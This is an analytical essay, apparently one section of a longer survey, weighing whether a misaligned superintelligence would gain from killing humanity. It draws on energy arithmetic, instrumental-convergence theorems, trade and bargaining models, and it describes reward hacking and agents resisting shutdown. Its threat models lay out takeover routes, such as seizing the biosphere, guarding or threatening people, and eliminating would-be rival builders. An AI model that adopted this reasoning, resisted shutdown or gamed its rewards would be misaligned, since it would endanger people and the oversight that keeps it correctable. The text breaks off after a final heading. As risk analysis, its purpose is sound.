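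The agent in the model is also a perfect maximiser that foresees the results of everything it does. A goal that seems modest need not restrain such an agent. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could go on collecting resources to recount the paperclips, because each count makes it slightly more certain of success. He adds that it would do this only if it had no better option. Since each extra count is worth less than the last, even a small risk of losing the paperclips in a fight would be enough reason to leave people alone.

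### Twelve seconds of sunlight

Whether an AI would gain from taking the region where people live depends on what is in it. Soares quotes Yudkowsky's remark that an AI could use the atoms people are made of, and adds that living things also contain a lot of energy. He recalled, without rechecking the figure, that burning a square metre of the biosphere gives about ten times as much energy as collecting the sunlight that falls on that area in a day.

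The energy stored in all of Earth's living matter equals about 30 hours of the sunlight that reaches the top of the atmosphere. Schramski, Gattie and Brown (2015), in *Human domination of the biosphere*, estimate the stored energy at 19 zettajoules (1 ZJ is 10²¹ joules). They assume that living matter contains about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, with 35 billion joules per tonne. Sunlight arrives at about 173,000 terawatts, or 15 ZJ a day.

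*The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates that living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, with the true figure probably within a factor of 1.7 of that. Humans account for 0.06 billion tonnes, or about 0.01%. At the same energy per tonne, all human bodies together hold about 0.002 ZJ.

| Source of energy | Amount | Time in which the Earth receives as much sunlight |
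|---|---|---|
| All human bodies | 0.002 ZJ | 12 seconds |
| Humanity's energy use in a year | 0.57 ZJ | 55 minutes |
| All living matter | 19 ZJ | 30 hours |
| Recoverable fossil fuels | Less than 40 ZJ | Less than 3 days |
| Recoverable nuclear fuel | About 500 ZJ | About a month |
| One second of the Sun's total output | 383,000 ZJ | 70 years |

(The fuel estimates also come from Schramski and colleagues.)

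Soares's ratio of ten is roughly right for land. The living matter on a square metre of land contains about 110 million joules of energy on average, and about 15 million joules of sunlight reach the ground there each day, so the ratio is about seven. The figure for the whole planet is lower because the oceans contain little living matter and clouds and air block about half of the sunlight.

Taken literally, the remark about atoms describes a very weak motive. One person's body contains about 73 kilowatt-hours of energy, roughly what an electric car battery stores. To gain energy, an AI would have to find, overpower and process each person using less than that. Plants contain 7,500 times as much carbon as people do and don't resist. The atoms aren't scarce either, since bodies consist mostly of oxygen, carbon, hydrogen and nitrogen.

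The remark makes more sense if it refers to everything people depend on. Schramski and colleagues report that humans have transformed about 83% of the planet's ice-free land and take around 40% of what land plants produce each year. Because all human food comes from living things, an AI that took the land, plants or sunlight for its own use could starve everyone without using any atoms from their bodies. People have treated other living things in much the same way, without bearing them any ill will. By the same estimates, living matter held about 35 zettajoules of energy at the time of the Roman Empire, and humans have since removed nearly half of it, mostly by clearing forests.

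The value of all this living matter also depends on how large the AI's economy is. If it used as much energy as humanity does today, burning the biosphere would power it for 33 years. An AI that could collect all of the Sun's light would get the same amount of energy in 50 millionths of a second. So the AI would gain the most from burning the biosphere early on, when it would also be least able to overcome human resistance.

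Besides his argument about the biosphere, Soares points out that an AI could kill everyone by capturing the Sun's energy. It might surround the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), which would freeze the Earth. The Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output, so the AI would lose very little by leaving a gap for it, but a completely indifferent AI would have no reason to give up even that.

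### Too hot to live in

An AI might make the Earth uninhabitable long before it could enclose the Sun in a Dyson sphere. In the comments on Soares's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called the by-products of rapid industrialisation a much more important and more plausible danger to people than a Dyson sphere. Very fast growth in AI-run energy use and manufacturing could poison the air or change the climate in many ways, but waste heat is the easiest to calculate, because nearly all the energy machines use ends up as heat.

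The Earth absorbs about 122,000 TW of sunlight and must radiate the same amount back into space to keep a steady temperature. Humanity's energy use, about 18 TW, barely affects this balance. The heat a body radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so if industry adds a fraction f to the heat the Earth must radiate, the Earth's absolute temperature is multiplied by (1 + f)^¼. The average surface temperature is now about 288 kelvin, or 15°C.

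| Extra heat, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Energy use compared with today's | Doublings needed | Rise in average temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 68 times | 6 | 0.7°C |
| 10% | 680 times | 9 to 10 | 7°C |
| 100% | 6,800 times | 13 | 54°C |

If the AI's energy use started at today's human level and doubled every year, the planet would warm by 54°C in 13 years. The average temperature would then be about 70°C, and no one could live outdoors. This rough calculation leaves out melting ice, extra water vapour and everything else that would change as the planet warmed.

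At 680 times today's energy use, the 500 ZJ of recoverable nuclear fuel that Schramski and colleagues estimate would last about 16 months. Growth beyond that would require fusion power or sunlight collected in space and sent down to Earth. Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat, since most of the light they catch would have warmed the planet anyway, but enough of them would leave no room for crops.

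The AI might also have its own reasons to avoid overheating the Earth, since computers need cooling. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that it may be easier to run computers in space. An AI that moved its heavy industry off the planet for this reason would spare people by accident. Their theorem doesn't help settle whether an AI would spare people, because their model assumes that the agent's actions in one region can't directly change the state of another, while a real AI could ruin the region where people live without taking anything from it.

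How fast the AI expands would depend partly on whether it had competitors. An AI in sole control of the world would lose little by building more slowly or building elsewhere first. Christiano argued that if several AIs were fighting one another, a few days' lead could win one of them a much larger share of everything, so slowing down to protect the climate would be too risky for any of them. He thought this was the most likely reason for humanity to die out after a takeover. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly. Another commenter suggested that several AIs might agree to divide everything among themselves and leave people out of the negotiations. Such a deal would remove the need to hurry, but it would not give any of the AIs a reason to keep the Earth cool.

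### The next superintelligence

An AI with no use for anything people have might still fear that they would switch it off. But an AI capable of killing everyone would probably have little to fear from being switched off, so this threat matters most to weaker systems. Soares's post emphasises a different threat that could last longer. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be able to threaten the first even if people could not.

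The threat of humans building a rival AI could be a much stronger motive than the resource one. Suppose that people, if left alone, have a 1% chance of building a rival that takes half of what the first AI would otherwise get from the Sun. The first AI then expects to lose 0.5% of the Sun's output, which is 11 million times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. These numbers are invented, but even a far smaller chance of a rival would matter more to the AI than the Earth's energy. In a footnote, Bostrom is sure that humans are resources and less sure that they are threats, but the threat could easily be the stronger motive.

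It is less clear why the AI would respond by killing people. Building a superintelligence takes advanced chips, large data centres and a lot of electricity, so an AI that controlled these could disarm humanity and let people get on with their lives, perhaps under guard. Soares considers this in a footnote and thinks killing people sounds much easier than monitoring them closely enough to stop every attempt to build a rival, especially since they would keep trying to evade the monitoring. He gave a low probability to a future in which people survive but are confined to the solar system with simple technology.

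Carl Shulman, another researcher, replied in the comments that guarding people would take few resources, because a society of AIs would already have extremely secure AI systems and robots everywhere and could make more of them. He thought that even several superintelligent police officers for every human would require little compared with the energy people need to stay alive, and that the total would be far less than a trillionth of the AIs' resources. He also thought that people need not be confined to the solar system or to simple technology, because the AIs could avoid both restrictions with few resources.

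Guarding humans would take very little power compared with the Sun's output. A human body runs on about 100 watts. If guarding each person took ten times that, guarding 8 billion people would take 8 TW. That is less than half the power humanity uses now, and about one part in 48 trillion of the Sun's output.

But killing people might take even fewer resources than guarding against them, and a completely indifferent AI would do it for any advantage. Because guarding against people would take so little, the choice would depend mostly on the risk that remained. Christiano estimated that even a moderately advanced civilisation could get the chance of serious trouble from humans well below one in a billion, using much less than a trillionth of its resources. If that trouble meant losing half of everything, the AI's average loss from a one in a billion chance would be about equal to all the sunlight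 that reaches the Earth. Killing everyone would lower the AI's risk only if the attempt had less than a one in a billion chance of going equally badly wrong. Few plans against billions of people who want to live could be that reliable, though an AI that already had perfect guards might have one.

Shulman's reply therefore doesn't prove that an indifferent AI would spare anyone, but it does show that killing people already under guard would add so little to S that a slight use or concern for them could outweigh the gain. Soares meant his post to cover only AIs with no concern for people, and he believes that giving an AI even a little would be almost as hard as aligning it fully.

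Guarding people would be harder for an AI that had just begun to take over and had few robots. Christiano thought that killing most people might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win a conflict, since it might have no other way to be sure they were harmless. An AI would be least able to kill everyone at this stage, when it had the most reason to fear them. Once it had won, it could guard people instead of killing them.

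## Whether removing humans serves most goals

In the arguments so far, whether an AI would gain from killing people depends on what it wants and how secure it is. Bostrom makes a broader claim, called instrumental convergence, that agents with very different goals would all seek resources and safety. If he is right, people would have reason to fear a superintelligence without knowing anything about its goal. Several philosophers have tested this claim by asking how many goals it covers.

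Gallow imagines an AI that wants only to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Greater intelligence, better technology and more money would all be useful if the AI already had them, but acquiring them would delay the milk. Killing humanity would leave nobody to run the shop, and would take even longer.

Bostrom runs together two claims: that having something would help an agent, and that it is rational for the agent to pursue it. Gallow separates them with an example. He says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the money less than the time it would take and he might fail. When people say that an AI "would be incentivised" to gain power, they could mean either claim, but only the second would let us predict what the AI will do.

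Some people reply that a superintelligence could acquire resources so easily that the costs would hardly matter. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes low costs is assuming something about the AI's desires. This answer is only partly convincing, because a more capable AI would need less time and fail less often whatever it wanted. But even a very capable AI would need some time to conquer the world, and the AI fetching milk has no time to spare for that.

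### Drawing desires at random

One harmless goal proves little against a claim about most goals. Gallow therefore works out what an AI would tend to do if its desires were a random draw:

1. List every way the world could turn out, as far as the AI knows. Gallow calls each of these a "world".
2. Give each world a number for how much the AI wants it. Any assignment of numbers counts as a possible set of desires.
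3. Draw the numbers at random without favouring any world. Each number has the same average, is as likely to fall a given distance above the average as below it, and reveals nothing about the others.
4. Describe a choice, and assume that the AI takes the option with the highest expected value.
5. Calculate how often each option wins. With n options, random desires are biased towards any option that wins more often than 1 time in n.

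Each possible world an AI could bring about includes what the AI did to get there. An AI that wants to calculate pi might therefore dislike stopping to seize the Earth, even if it could calculate more digits afterwards.

Gallow finds no bias in a single choice between two options. An AI with random desires is as likely to prefer killing everyone to leaving them alone as the reverse. These even odds are less alarming than they sound, because they also apply to a choice between killing everyone and dancing the Macarena, and a real AI would have far more than two options. Gallow does find three biases that appear when there are more options or when one choice leads to another.

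An AI with random desires is more likely to prefer options that leave less to chance. Suppose one option has a certain outcome, another has two equally likely outcomes, and a third has four. If the value the AI places on each outcome is drawn at random from a bell curve, these options are best about 38%, 33% and 29% of the time, the same percentages as in one of Gallow's examples. The value of an uncertain option is an average of several random values, so it tends to be middling, while the option with a certain outcome is more often the best and also more often the worst.

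The AI also tends to keep its desires. Suppose it will soon choose between two prizes, A and B, and could first change its desires so that it would certainly choose A. If it keeps its desires, it can take whichever prize it likes better. It will therefore change them only if it values "change, then get A" above both "keep, then get A" and "keep, then get B". When the three values come from the same distribution, this happens a third of the time, so the AI keeps its desires two thirds of the time.

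An AI with a randomly chosen goal also tends to keep more choices open. Suppose it can take one prize today or wait and choose from nine later ones. If each of the ten is equally likely to be its favourite, it will wait 90% of the time.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, greater intelligence, better technology or more resources. An AI that made itself more intelligent might leave more to chance, because it couldn't predict its later decisions. Keeping choices open can even be dangerous. Suppose an AI can play up to ten rounds of Russian roulette and can stop safely before any round. Ten of its eleven possible plans begin with pulling the trigger, so if it is equally likely to adopt each plan, it will probably play the first round.

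### Certainty and people

The AI in Gallow's model is biased towards leaving less to chance because an option that guarantees its favourite outcome is the best way to get it, not because it likes predictability itself. The bias therefore doesn't support the guess that a rational machine would prefer a predictable world. If the AI's favourite outcome includes people, the same bias favours keeping them.

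Like Sotala, Gallow doubts that a future without people would be more predictable. Even if it were, the attempt to remove them might not be, because its outcome could depend on how they responded. He measures how little an option leaves to chance by adding the squares of its outcomes' probabilities, so a higher total means less is left to chance (he then takes the square root, which does not change the ranking). Suppose that leaving people alone has five equally likely outcomes, for a total of 5 × 0.2² = 0.20. An attack has a 35% chance of a single, fully predictable success and a 5% chance of each of 13 other outcomes, for a total of 0.35² + 13 × 0.05², or about 0.16. The attack leaves more to chance, and would do so unless its chance of success rose to about 42%. These probabilities are invented, and dividing the outcomes more finely would change the totals.

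Gallow adds that an outcome can be more likely than the alternatives and still be unlikely. For example, people asked to pick a number between one and a billion will choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they will rarely choose either.

### A graph with four places to stop

A better-known mathematical result about keeping options open comes from *Optimal policies tend to seek power* (2021), in which Alexander Turner and colleagues study an agent that moves among a finite number of states and receives a reward for each state it visits. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad explains a simplified version of their theorem and argues that it cannot support fears of a catastrophe.

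Suppose an agent can either switch itself off forever or enter a room at point A. Once inside, it can stay at A, or move to B or C and stay there. The four places it could end up (Off, A, B and C) are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. A very patient agent cares almost entirely about where it ends up, so it enters the room unless Off is worth the most, which means it enters in 18 of the 24 possible orders. An agent that cares only about its next step enters if A is worth more than Off, which is true in 12 of them.

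Turner and colleagues prove something similar for much larger graphs. If one region contains a copy of another once the states are relabelled, and the agent has no other way into either, then at least as many arrangements of the rewards favour entering the larger region as favour entering the smaller one. This holds however much the agent discounts the future. This is what they mean when they say that "most" reward functions favour states with more options. An agent that is switched off is in a region with a single state and no way out, so they conclude that such agents tend to avoid being switched off. They also conjecture that far-sighted agents will tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents".

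Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown is different from disempowering humanity. Resistance to shutdown would help explain why people couldn't stop an AI that was already trying to disempower them, but not why it was trying. Power in the theorem also means being well placed to achieve one's goals, and an AI that wanted to save the whales would seek that too. This objection slightly understates what the theorem implies, since an AI that resists shutdown has at least one reason to act against whoever controls the switch. But it could do so by disabling the switch, without disempowering humanity.

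He also objects that the counting is too easy to manipulate. Designers could add "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states (such as counting different numbers of sheep) that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has 96 states, the room has three and Off has one, a patient agent will choose Dreamland in 96% of the possible arrangements of rewards. If the theorem predicts what real AIs will do, designers could make them safe by telling them about Dreamland. But if a clever AI would see that counting sheep is much like being switched off, the number of states is a poor guide to what it will choose, and the argument that it would avoid shutdown also fails.

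Thorstad also questions how much we can learn about an actual agent by rearranging rewards. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Three quarters of the ways to rearrange those numbers would make him prefer a crime to helping her. But his values weren't assigned at random, so it doesn't follow that he is lucky not to be a criminal.

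### What training changes

An AI's goals would not be chosen at random, and Gallow treats them as random only for the sake of argument. He acknowledges that an AI trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than to want any other particular thing.

An AI whose desires are not random could be more or less dangerous than one with the random desires in Gallow's model. In that model, how much an AI wants a world with 1,000 paperclips is independent of how much it wants one with 1,001. But under most goals that people can describe, similar worlds have similar value, and under many of them, more of something is better. The lack of a general bias towards resources among random desires is therefore weak evidence about an AI that wants paperclips. However, training could also give an AI a strong aversion to hurting people, whereas random desires would be just as likely to include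 a strong desire to hurt them.

Thorstad accepts that training will go wrong to some degree. He cites an agent that was rewarded when few tomatoes looked unwatered, so it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. Another agent was supposed to open chests with keys, but it learned to value the keys themselves and collected them while ignoring the chests. However, "misaligned" is broad enough to also cover an AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea. A catastrophe requires an AI that cares far too little about avoiding human disempowerment, or wants something else enough to outweigh that concern.

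Thorstad doubts that ordinary training errors would go that far. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has described an AI that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so it can test treatments. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, which he called far from the best model, whether it would do this. It refused and said its aim would be to save lives without causing needless harm. This is reasonable evidence that language models understand what such an instruction means, but much weaker evidence about what they would do with real power, because an AI can describe the right action without being motivated to take it.

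### Gum, poison and pi

Even an AI that wants resources may not want very many. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some other action, because fixed standards of comparison give absurd results. For example, suppose an action promotes a goal only if it makes success more likely than doing nothing would. Then a job applicant who is certain to be hired if he does nothing, and rejected otherwise, doesn't promote his goal by doing nothing.

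Sharadin uses a man called Brett to illustrate when a reason to do harm is dangerous. Almost whatever Brett wants, he is more likely to get it by cooking and eating people than by cooking and eating poison. This gives us no reason to fear Brett unless he is likely to face that choice. Similarly, seizing extreme amounts of resources would serve almost any goal better than acquiring none, but an AI would rarely have only those two options. The worrying claim is that extreme amounts are better than moderate ones, and this is false for many goals. Someone who wants a stick of gum is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to be middle-class would fail by getting too rich.

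The same test can be applied to killing everyone:

| Kind of goal | Example | What killing everyone would do |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | Buy one stick of gum | Add almost nothing, and probably close the shop |
| Local | Keep one warehouse in order | Help only against people who might interfere with the warehouse |
| Short-term | Bring milk as soon as possible | Take far too long |
| About living people | Cure everyone who has cancer | Make the goal impossible |
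| About a human problem disappearing | Reduce cases of human cancer to zero | Achieve the goal |
| Open-ended | Calculate as many digits of pi as possible | Help if the extra resources and safety are worth the cost and risk |

Only one of the two cancer goals requires patients to survive, although the goals sound almost the same. Even a goal about living people doesn't guarantee that they will be treated well, as Russell's example shows. Bounded goals are safer, but a perfect maximiser could still find a use for extra resources, as Bostrom's AI does when it keeps recounting its 32 paperclips.

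Defenders of the convergence claim can reply that ambitious goals are the ones that matter, since nobody would build a superintelligence for a task as trivial as buying gum. Sharadin answers that Bostrom's argument was meant to apply whatever the AI's goal, and that nobody has shown that most of the goals an AI might have are open-ended. This criticism is fair but offers limited reassurance, because a single sufficiently powerful AI with an open-ended goal could cause a catastrophe even if every other AI had a modest one. Companies also have strong reasons to build AIs that can carry out large projects, though a large project such as curing a disease can still have an end.

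His other answer applies even to open-ended goals. Having extreme resources may be better than having moderate ones, but *trying* to get them is harder and can fail more disastrously. An AI that tries to take the whole planet to calculate pi may end up with no computers at all. A more capable AI would run less risk, so this answer gets weaker as the gap in capability between the AI and everyone else grows.

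### Power within reach

Tarsney (2025) thinks the convergence claim contains some truth that its critics have overlooked (*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*). He measures an agent's power by the range of "lotteries" (lists of possible outcomes with their probabilities) it can bring about. An agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty has absolute power, while one that can do nothing has only one lottery available.

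Like Gallow, he considers an agent with randomly generated goals, but he makes weaker assumptions about how they are generated. He assumes that the process treats all outcomes alike, rules out no set of goals in advance, and has no chance of producing an agent that values every outcome equally. He then compares four ways one position might give an agent more power than another.

| The more powerful position offers | A random agent's choice |
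|---|---|
| Every lottery the other offers, and some others | More likely than not to take it |
| A range that extends beyond the other's in every direction | Almost certain to take it |
| Every lottery the other offers after some outcomes swap places, and some others | At least as likely to take it as not |
| A range that extends beyond the other's in every direction after such a swap | More likely than not to take it |

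On Tarsney's account, survival usually gives an AI more power. Destruction leaves it with a single lottery, meaning one set of possible outcomes and their probabilities, and it could normally get the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing. Information also never reduces an AI's power if the AI gives up nothing to get it, because the AI can ignore it. Gallow found no general bias towards survival partly because he lets an AI care about how an outcome comes about, including its own actions. Tarsney's agents care only about final outcomes, and he compares survival with destruction in cases where the AI gives up nothing else to survive.

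Most real choices give an agent more of one kind of power and less of another. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an AI has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An AI that only wants to avoid one outcome always succeeds with the first option, but only 5/6 of the time with the second. An AI that wants just one of the outcomes succeeds 1/3 of the time with the first option and 1/2 of the time with the second. Tarsney proves that, because of such tradeoffs, no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose.

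The exception is near-absolute power, which would be attractive for almost any goal. An AI with a good chance of getting it would probably try, unless it would have to sacrifice too much in the attempt or its prospects were already very good. An AI surrounded by strong rivals would have much less reason to try. Tarsney also points out that exact probabilities hardly matter for deciding whether to worry, since even a 50% chance that the first superintelligence would seek power would be more than enough reason. This is a good reply to Gallow's reminder that "more likely" does not mean "likely", but the chance that an AI would seek power tells us little about how often a power-seeking AI would kill.

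### From power to killing

Thorstad thinks people who make the usual argument conflate three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI might have similar scruples. Whether it would is part of the dispute, but the comparison shows that the argument depends on assuming it wouldn't.

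An AI could also gain a great deal of power without taking any from people. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers, but who would each accept any toppings another friend suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and none has a reason to disempower the others. But if agents want different things and won't defer to each other, one can get its way only if the others can't stop it. An AI that wanted something most people opposed would then have a reason to weaken them.

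Weakening people still doesn't require killing them. An AI would have a motive to kill them only if it gained more from their deaths than from confining them, regulating them or moving away. Neither these theorems nor the theorem about resources in the previous section makes that comparison.

### Keeping people as an option

Extinction is also hard to undo, which matters if agents tend to keep their options open. Gallow suggests that a future without people might involve fewer choices, since other thinking agents tend to force decisions. The theorems do not show whether killing people would leave an agent with more or fewer options, so what follows is an inference from them.

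Suppose an AI has secure control of the world and could kill everyone whenever it liked. Waiting lets it choose any future, with or without people, while killing everyone now rules out the futures with people. By Tarsney's first definition, waiting therefore gives it more power. Suppose also that there are four possible futures, two with people and two without, and each is equally likely to be the AI's favourite. Half of the time its favourite includes people, so it strictly prefers to wait. The other half of the time it does equally well either way, so it never strictly prefers to kill everyone now.

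Sparing people to keep options open makes sense only if the AI loses nothing by waiting and people can't use the delay to take away its control. An AI that needed the land immediately would lose something by leaving people on it. If people could shut the AI down, leaving them alive would put all its other options at risk, but so would an attack that might fail. If waiting carried a 10% chance of being shut down, and attacking carried a 65% chance of failing and being shut down, the AI would keep its options open better by waiting. If it could recreate people later from stored records, killing them would close fewer options.

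An AI with secure control has a reason to delay killing people, because waiting preserves its options. One whose control is insecure may have a reason to act sooner. In either case, an AI that kept people alive only to preserve its options could still kill them once it had settled on a future without them.

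## Human inefficiency, trade and the cost of conflict

Inefficiency at a job is a reason to replace a worker, but not to kill one. An employer who installs a faster machine gains nothing more by killing the person who used to do the work. The same reasoning applies to an AI, though some people expect it to get rid of humans simply because they sleep, make mistakes, and use food and land to do work that machines may soon do better.

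Suppose a technician does 1 unit of work a day and a robot could do 10. Giving the robot the job gains the AI 9 units a day, whether the technician goes home or dies. Killing him would add only what he would have used at home, such as food, electricity and the land under his house. The argument therefore also needs the premise that people occupy or use something the AI wants more than it wants to avoid the cost of removing them. In the comparison, human inefficiency lowers V but not C.

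V could also stay well above zero for a long time, because people could work for an AI, trade with it and agree not to fight it. These benefits would be in addition to what the AI might learn from people, or what outside parties might pay it to keep them alive.

### Work that AIs can't yet do for themselves

An AI that killed everyone today would soon stop running. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, calls such an act "suicide" for the AI, because people run the power plants and make the spare parts. Graphics processing units, the chips that run most large AIs, last about five to seven years, and making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever created.

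Ajeya Cotra works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In January 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she described a milestone she calls *self-sufficient AI*, meaning a population of AIs, chips, robots and factories that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. The AIs would have to mine quartz, etch chips, build power stations and do all the repairs. She thinks this might happen within five years and is more likely than not within ten.

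In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra debates this forecast with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics. Lee expects people to remain necessary for much longer.

| Question | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| When will AIs be self-sufficient? | More likely than not within 10 years | Less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10–20% chance of never |
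| What holds robots back? | Mostly their brains | Also their hands, energy use, wear and cost of repair |
| What about know-how that nobody has written down? | AIs will train on it, or work it out by trial and error | Recovering it could take decades |
| How many people would an almost self-sufficient AI need? | Perhaps thousands | Far more, perhaps tens of millions |

Lee's doubts come partly from having been too optimistic before. Six years ago he watched small robots deliver lunches on a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The delivery company has since grown a great deal, but its robots are still not everywhere. This is good evidence that a working prototype can take many years to spread. It is weaker evidence about chip factories, because delivering lunches was never very profitable, while AI companies already want more chips than the factories can make.

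Even rapid growth would take time to produce enough robots. If factories make 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double their output every year, they won't have made 100 million until the 14th year. AIs could become self-sufficient sooner if they needed fewer robots, or if, as Cotra thinks possible, they invented tiny self-copying machines inspired by living cells. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) asks people who predict such inventions to think harder about the physical construction involved. But Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) argues from data on US industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. If he is right, the last stage of dependence could end quickly.

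An AI could start killing people before every factory was in place, as long as it was confident that its robots could build the missing ones before too many chips wore out. If a sixth of the remaining chips failed each year, 40% would be left after five years but less than 3% after 20. The AI could therefore survive a five-year gap in chip production, but probably not the decades that Lee thinks it might take to restart the world's chip factories without the people who run them now.

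Dependence also protects only the people the AI depends on. An AI that needed 80 million workers would depend on only 1% of humanity. It would still have good reason not to kill the other 99%, since the workers would probably stop cooperating and the supply chains would collapse. But this reason would weaken as robots took over more of the work. Being needed wouldn't keep people free either. Cotra thinks AIs could take over the world and stay in control while still relying on people for important physical tasks. Lee can imagine an AI directing workers through cameras and earpieces, though he hopes they wouldn't put up with it.

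### Why nobody trades with ants

Even once AIs could run everything themselves, they might still gain from trading with people. A common objection is that people don't trade with ants. In *We Don't Trade With Ants*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2023) points out that ants could do many useful jobs, such as cleaning the insides of pipes or chasing other insects off crops. She estimates that a million ants eat about $3 worth of sugar a day and could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5, while light cleaning by a person costs about $35 an hour. People don't hire ants because nobody can tell ants what to do or promise to pay them. AIs and people can talk to each other, so they wouldn't have this problem.

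Grace concedes that ants can do things people can't, whereas AIs may eventually be able to do everything people can. People would then be less useful to AIs than talking ants would be to people. But even a creature with no useful skills can offer to get out of the way. If ants understood that they would get a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the kitchen, they would leave, and nobody would have to go to the trouble of killing them. Similarly, people might be able to trade their cooperation to a powerful AI when they had nothing else to offer. How much the AI would give in return would depend on how much trouble they could cause by resisting.

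### Alice, Betty and the prime numbers

Economists have a standard reason to think that people could sell more than their cooperation. Someone has a *comparative advantage* at a task if they give up less than others would by doing it, even if they are worse at it. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) gives the example of Alice, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour. She could do her own taxes in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 in billings. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300, so Alice saves $200 by hiring her even though Betty is slower.

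Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, apply this to an AI that wants only to find prime numbers. Suppose it can use an hour on one of its chips either to find 100 primes or to steer a robot that services ten racks of computers. A person can service one rack an hour. By hiring people for ten hours of work, the AI frees an hour of chip time and finds 100 more primes. It should hire them if it gives up fewer than 100 primes to pay them.

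These numbers are invented, and the result depends on what else the AI could do with the resources that keep the workers alive. If machines could find 2 primes with the food, land and energy that support each hour of human work, the AI would give up 20 primes for ten hours of work and still come out 80 ahead by hiring people. If machines could find 15 primes with the same resources, the AI would give up 150, and it would do better to cover the farms with solar panels and service the racks itself.

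Salib and Goldstein recognise this problem. They think an AI short of chips could go on hiring people, who don't need advanced chips to live, but an AI short of energy would rather take the world's power stations and let people "starve in the dark". They suggest that a more powerful AI might avoid an energy shortage by building fusion reactors. But an AI with plenty of energy and robots could also build more chip factories, which would end the shortage that made people worth hiring. Farmland would be valuable to it too, because a field of solar panels captures at least ten times as much energy as a field of crops. The land that supplies the 100 watts a human body runs on could supply machines with a kilowatt or more.

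Comparative advantage also shows only that trading can be better than having nothing to do with each other. Alice hires Betty because the law doesn't let her take Betty's house. An AI that could take what people own would have a reason to trade only if trade were also better than theft.

### Horses and cows

Nate Soares uses farm animals to make a similar point in *But why would the AI kill us?* He thinks people still keep cows partly because nobody can yet turn a cow's parts into something more useful. He expects the number of cows to fall if laboratories learn to grow meat, just as the number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the car. He argues that an AI would likewise stop trading with people once it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner, or into a machine it didn't have to pay.

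The comparison with horses is a good argument that being useful would not protect people forever, but a weaker argument that an AI would kill them. People owned the horses, fed them and decided how many to breed, so the number of horses could fall without anyone wanting to harm them. Humans can feed themselves, so losing their jobs would not starve them unless the AI had also bought or taken the farmland. Horses that escape to empty land can live without an owner, and an AI would have a reason to hunt people who lived independently of it only if it wanted the land or feared them.

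### Dividing 100 without a war

Taking the land could start a war, which would destroy some of what the AI wanted. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and people and the AI would each have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both would do better with a peaceful split that gives each more than 40%. Political scientists use this kind of bargaining model to explain wars between countries, and Salib and Goldstein cite one of them, James Fearon.

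The odds need not be even. Suppose the resources are worth 100, the AI would win 70% of the time, and fighting would cost each side 20. The AI can then expect 0.7 × 100 − 20 = 50 from a war, and people can expect 0.3 × 100 − 20 = 10. Any agreement that gives the AI between 50 and 90 and leaves the rest for people is better for both than fighting. In general, if the AI's chance of winning is p, both sides do better with an agreement that gives the AI a share x where

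100p − (cost to the AI) < x < 100p + (cost to people)

Such a share always exists if fighting would use up or destroy anything that either side values, and both sides agree about p. But they may disagree about p, and people may not be able to live on the share left to them.

| Situation | Least the AI will accept | Least people will accept | Is peace possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 50 | 10 | Yes |
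| The AI thinks it would win 70% of the time, but people think they would win 80% of the time | 50 | 60 | No, because the demands add up to 110 |
| The AI would win 99% of the time, fighting costs each side 1, and people need 5 to survive | 98 | 5 | No, because the demands add up to 103 |

The last row is the most worrying for people facing a very powerful AI. As the AI loses less by fighting and becomes more certain to win, it has less reason to leave people anything. People would accept very little to avoid a war, but they need at least 5 to live. Even then, killing them gains the AI only 3 more than leaving them that 5, so it might spare them if they were even slightly useful to it alive.

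Bargaining can itself get people killed. Paul Christiano, in his comments on Soares's post, says that a weak AI might make threats to get people to back down, and carry out some of those threats. It would then have a motive to kill some people, but not everyone, since a threat works only on people who can still give in.

### When the AI is getting stronger

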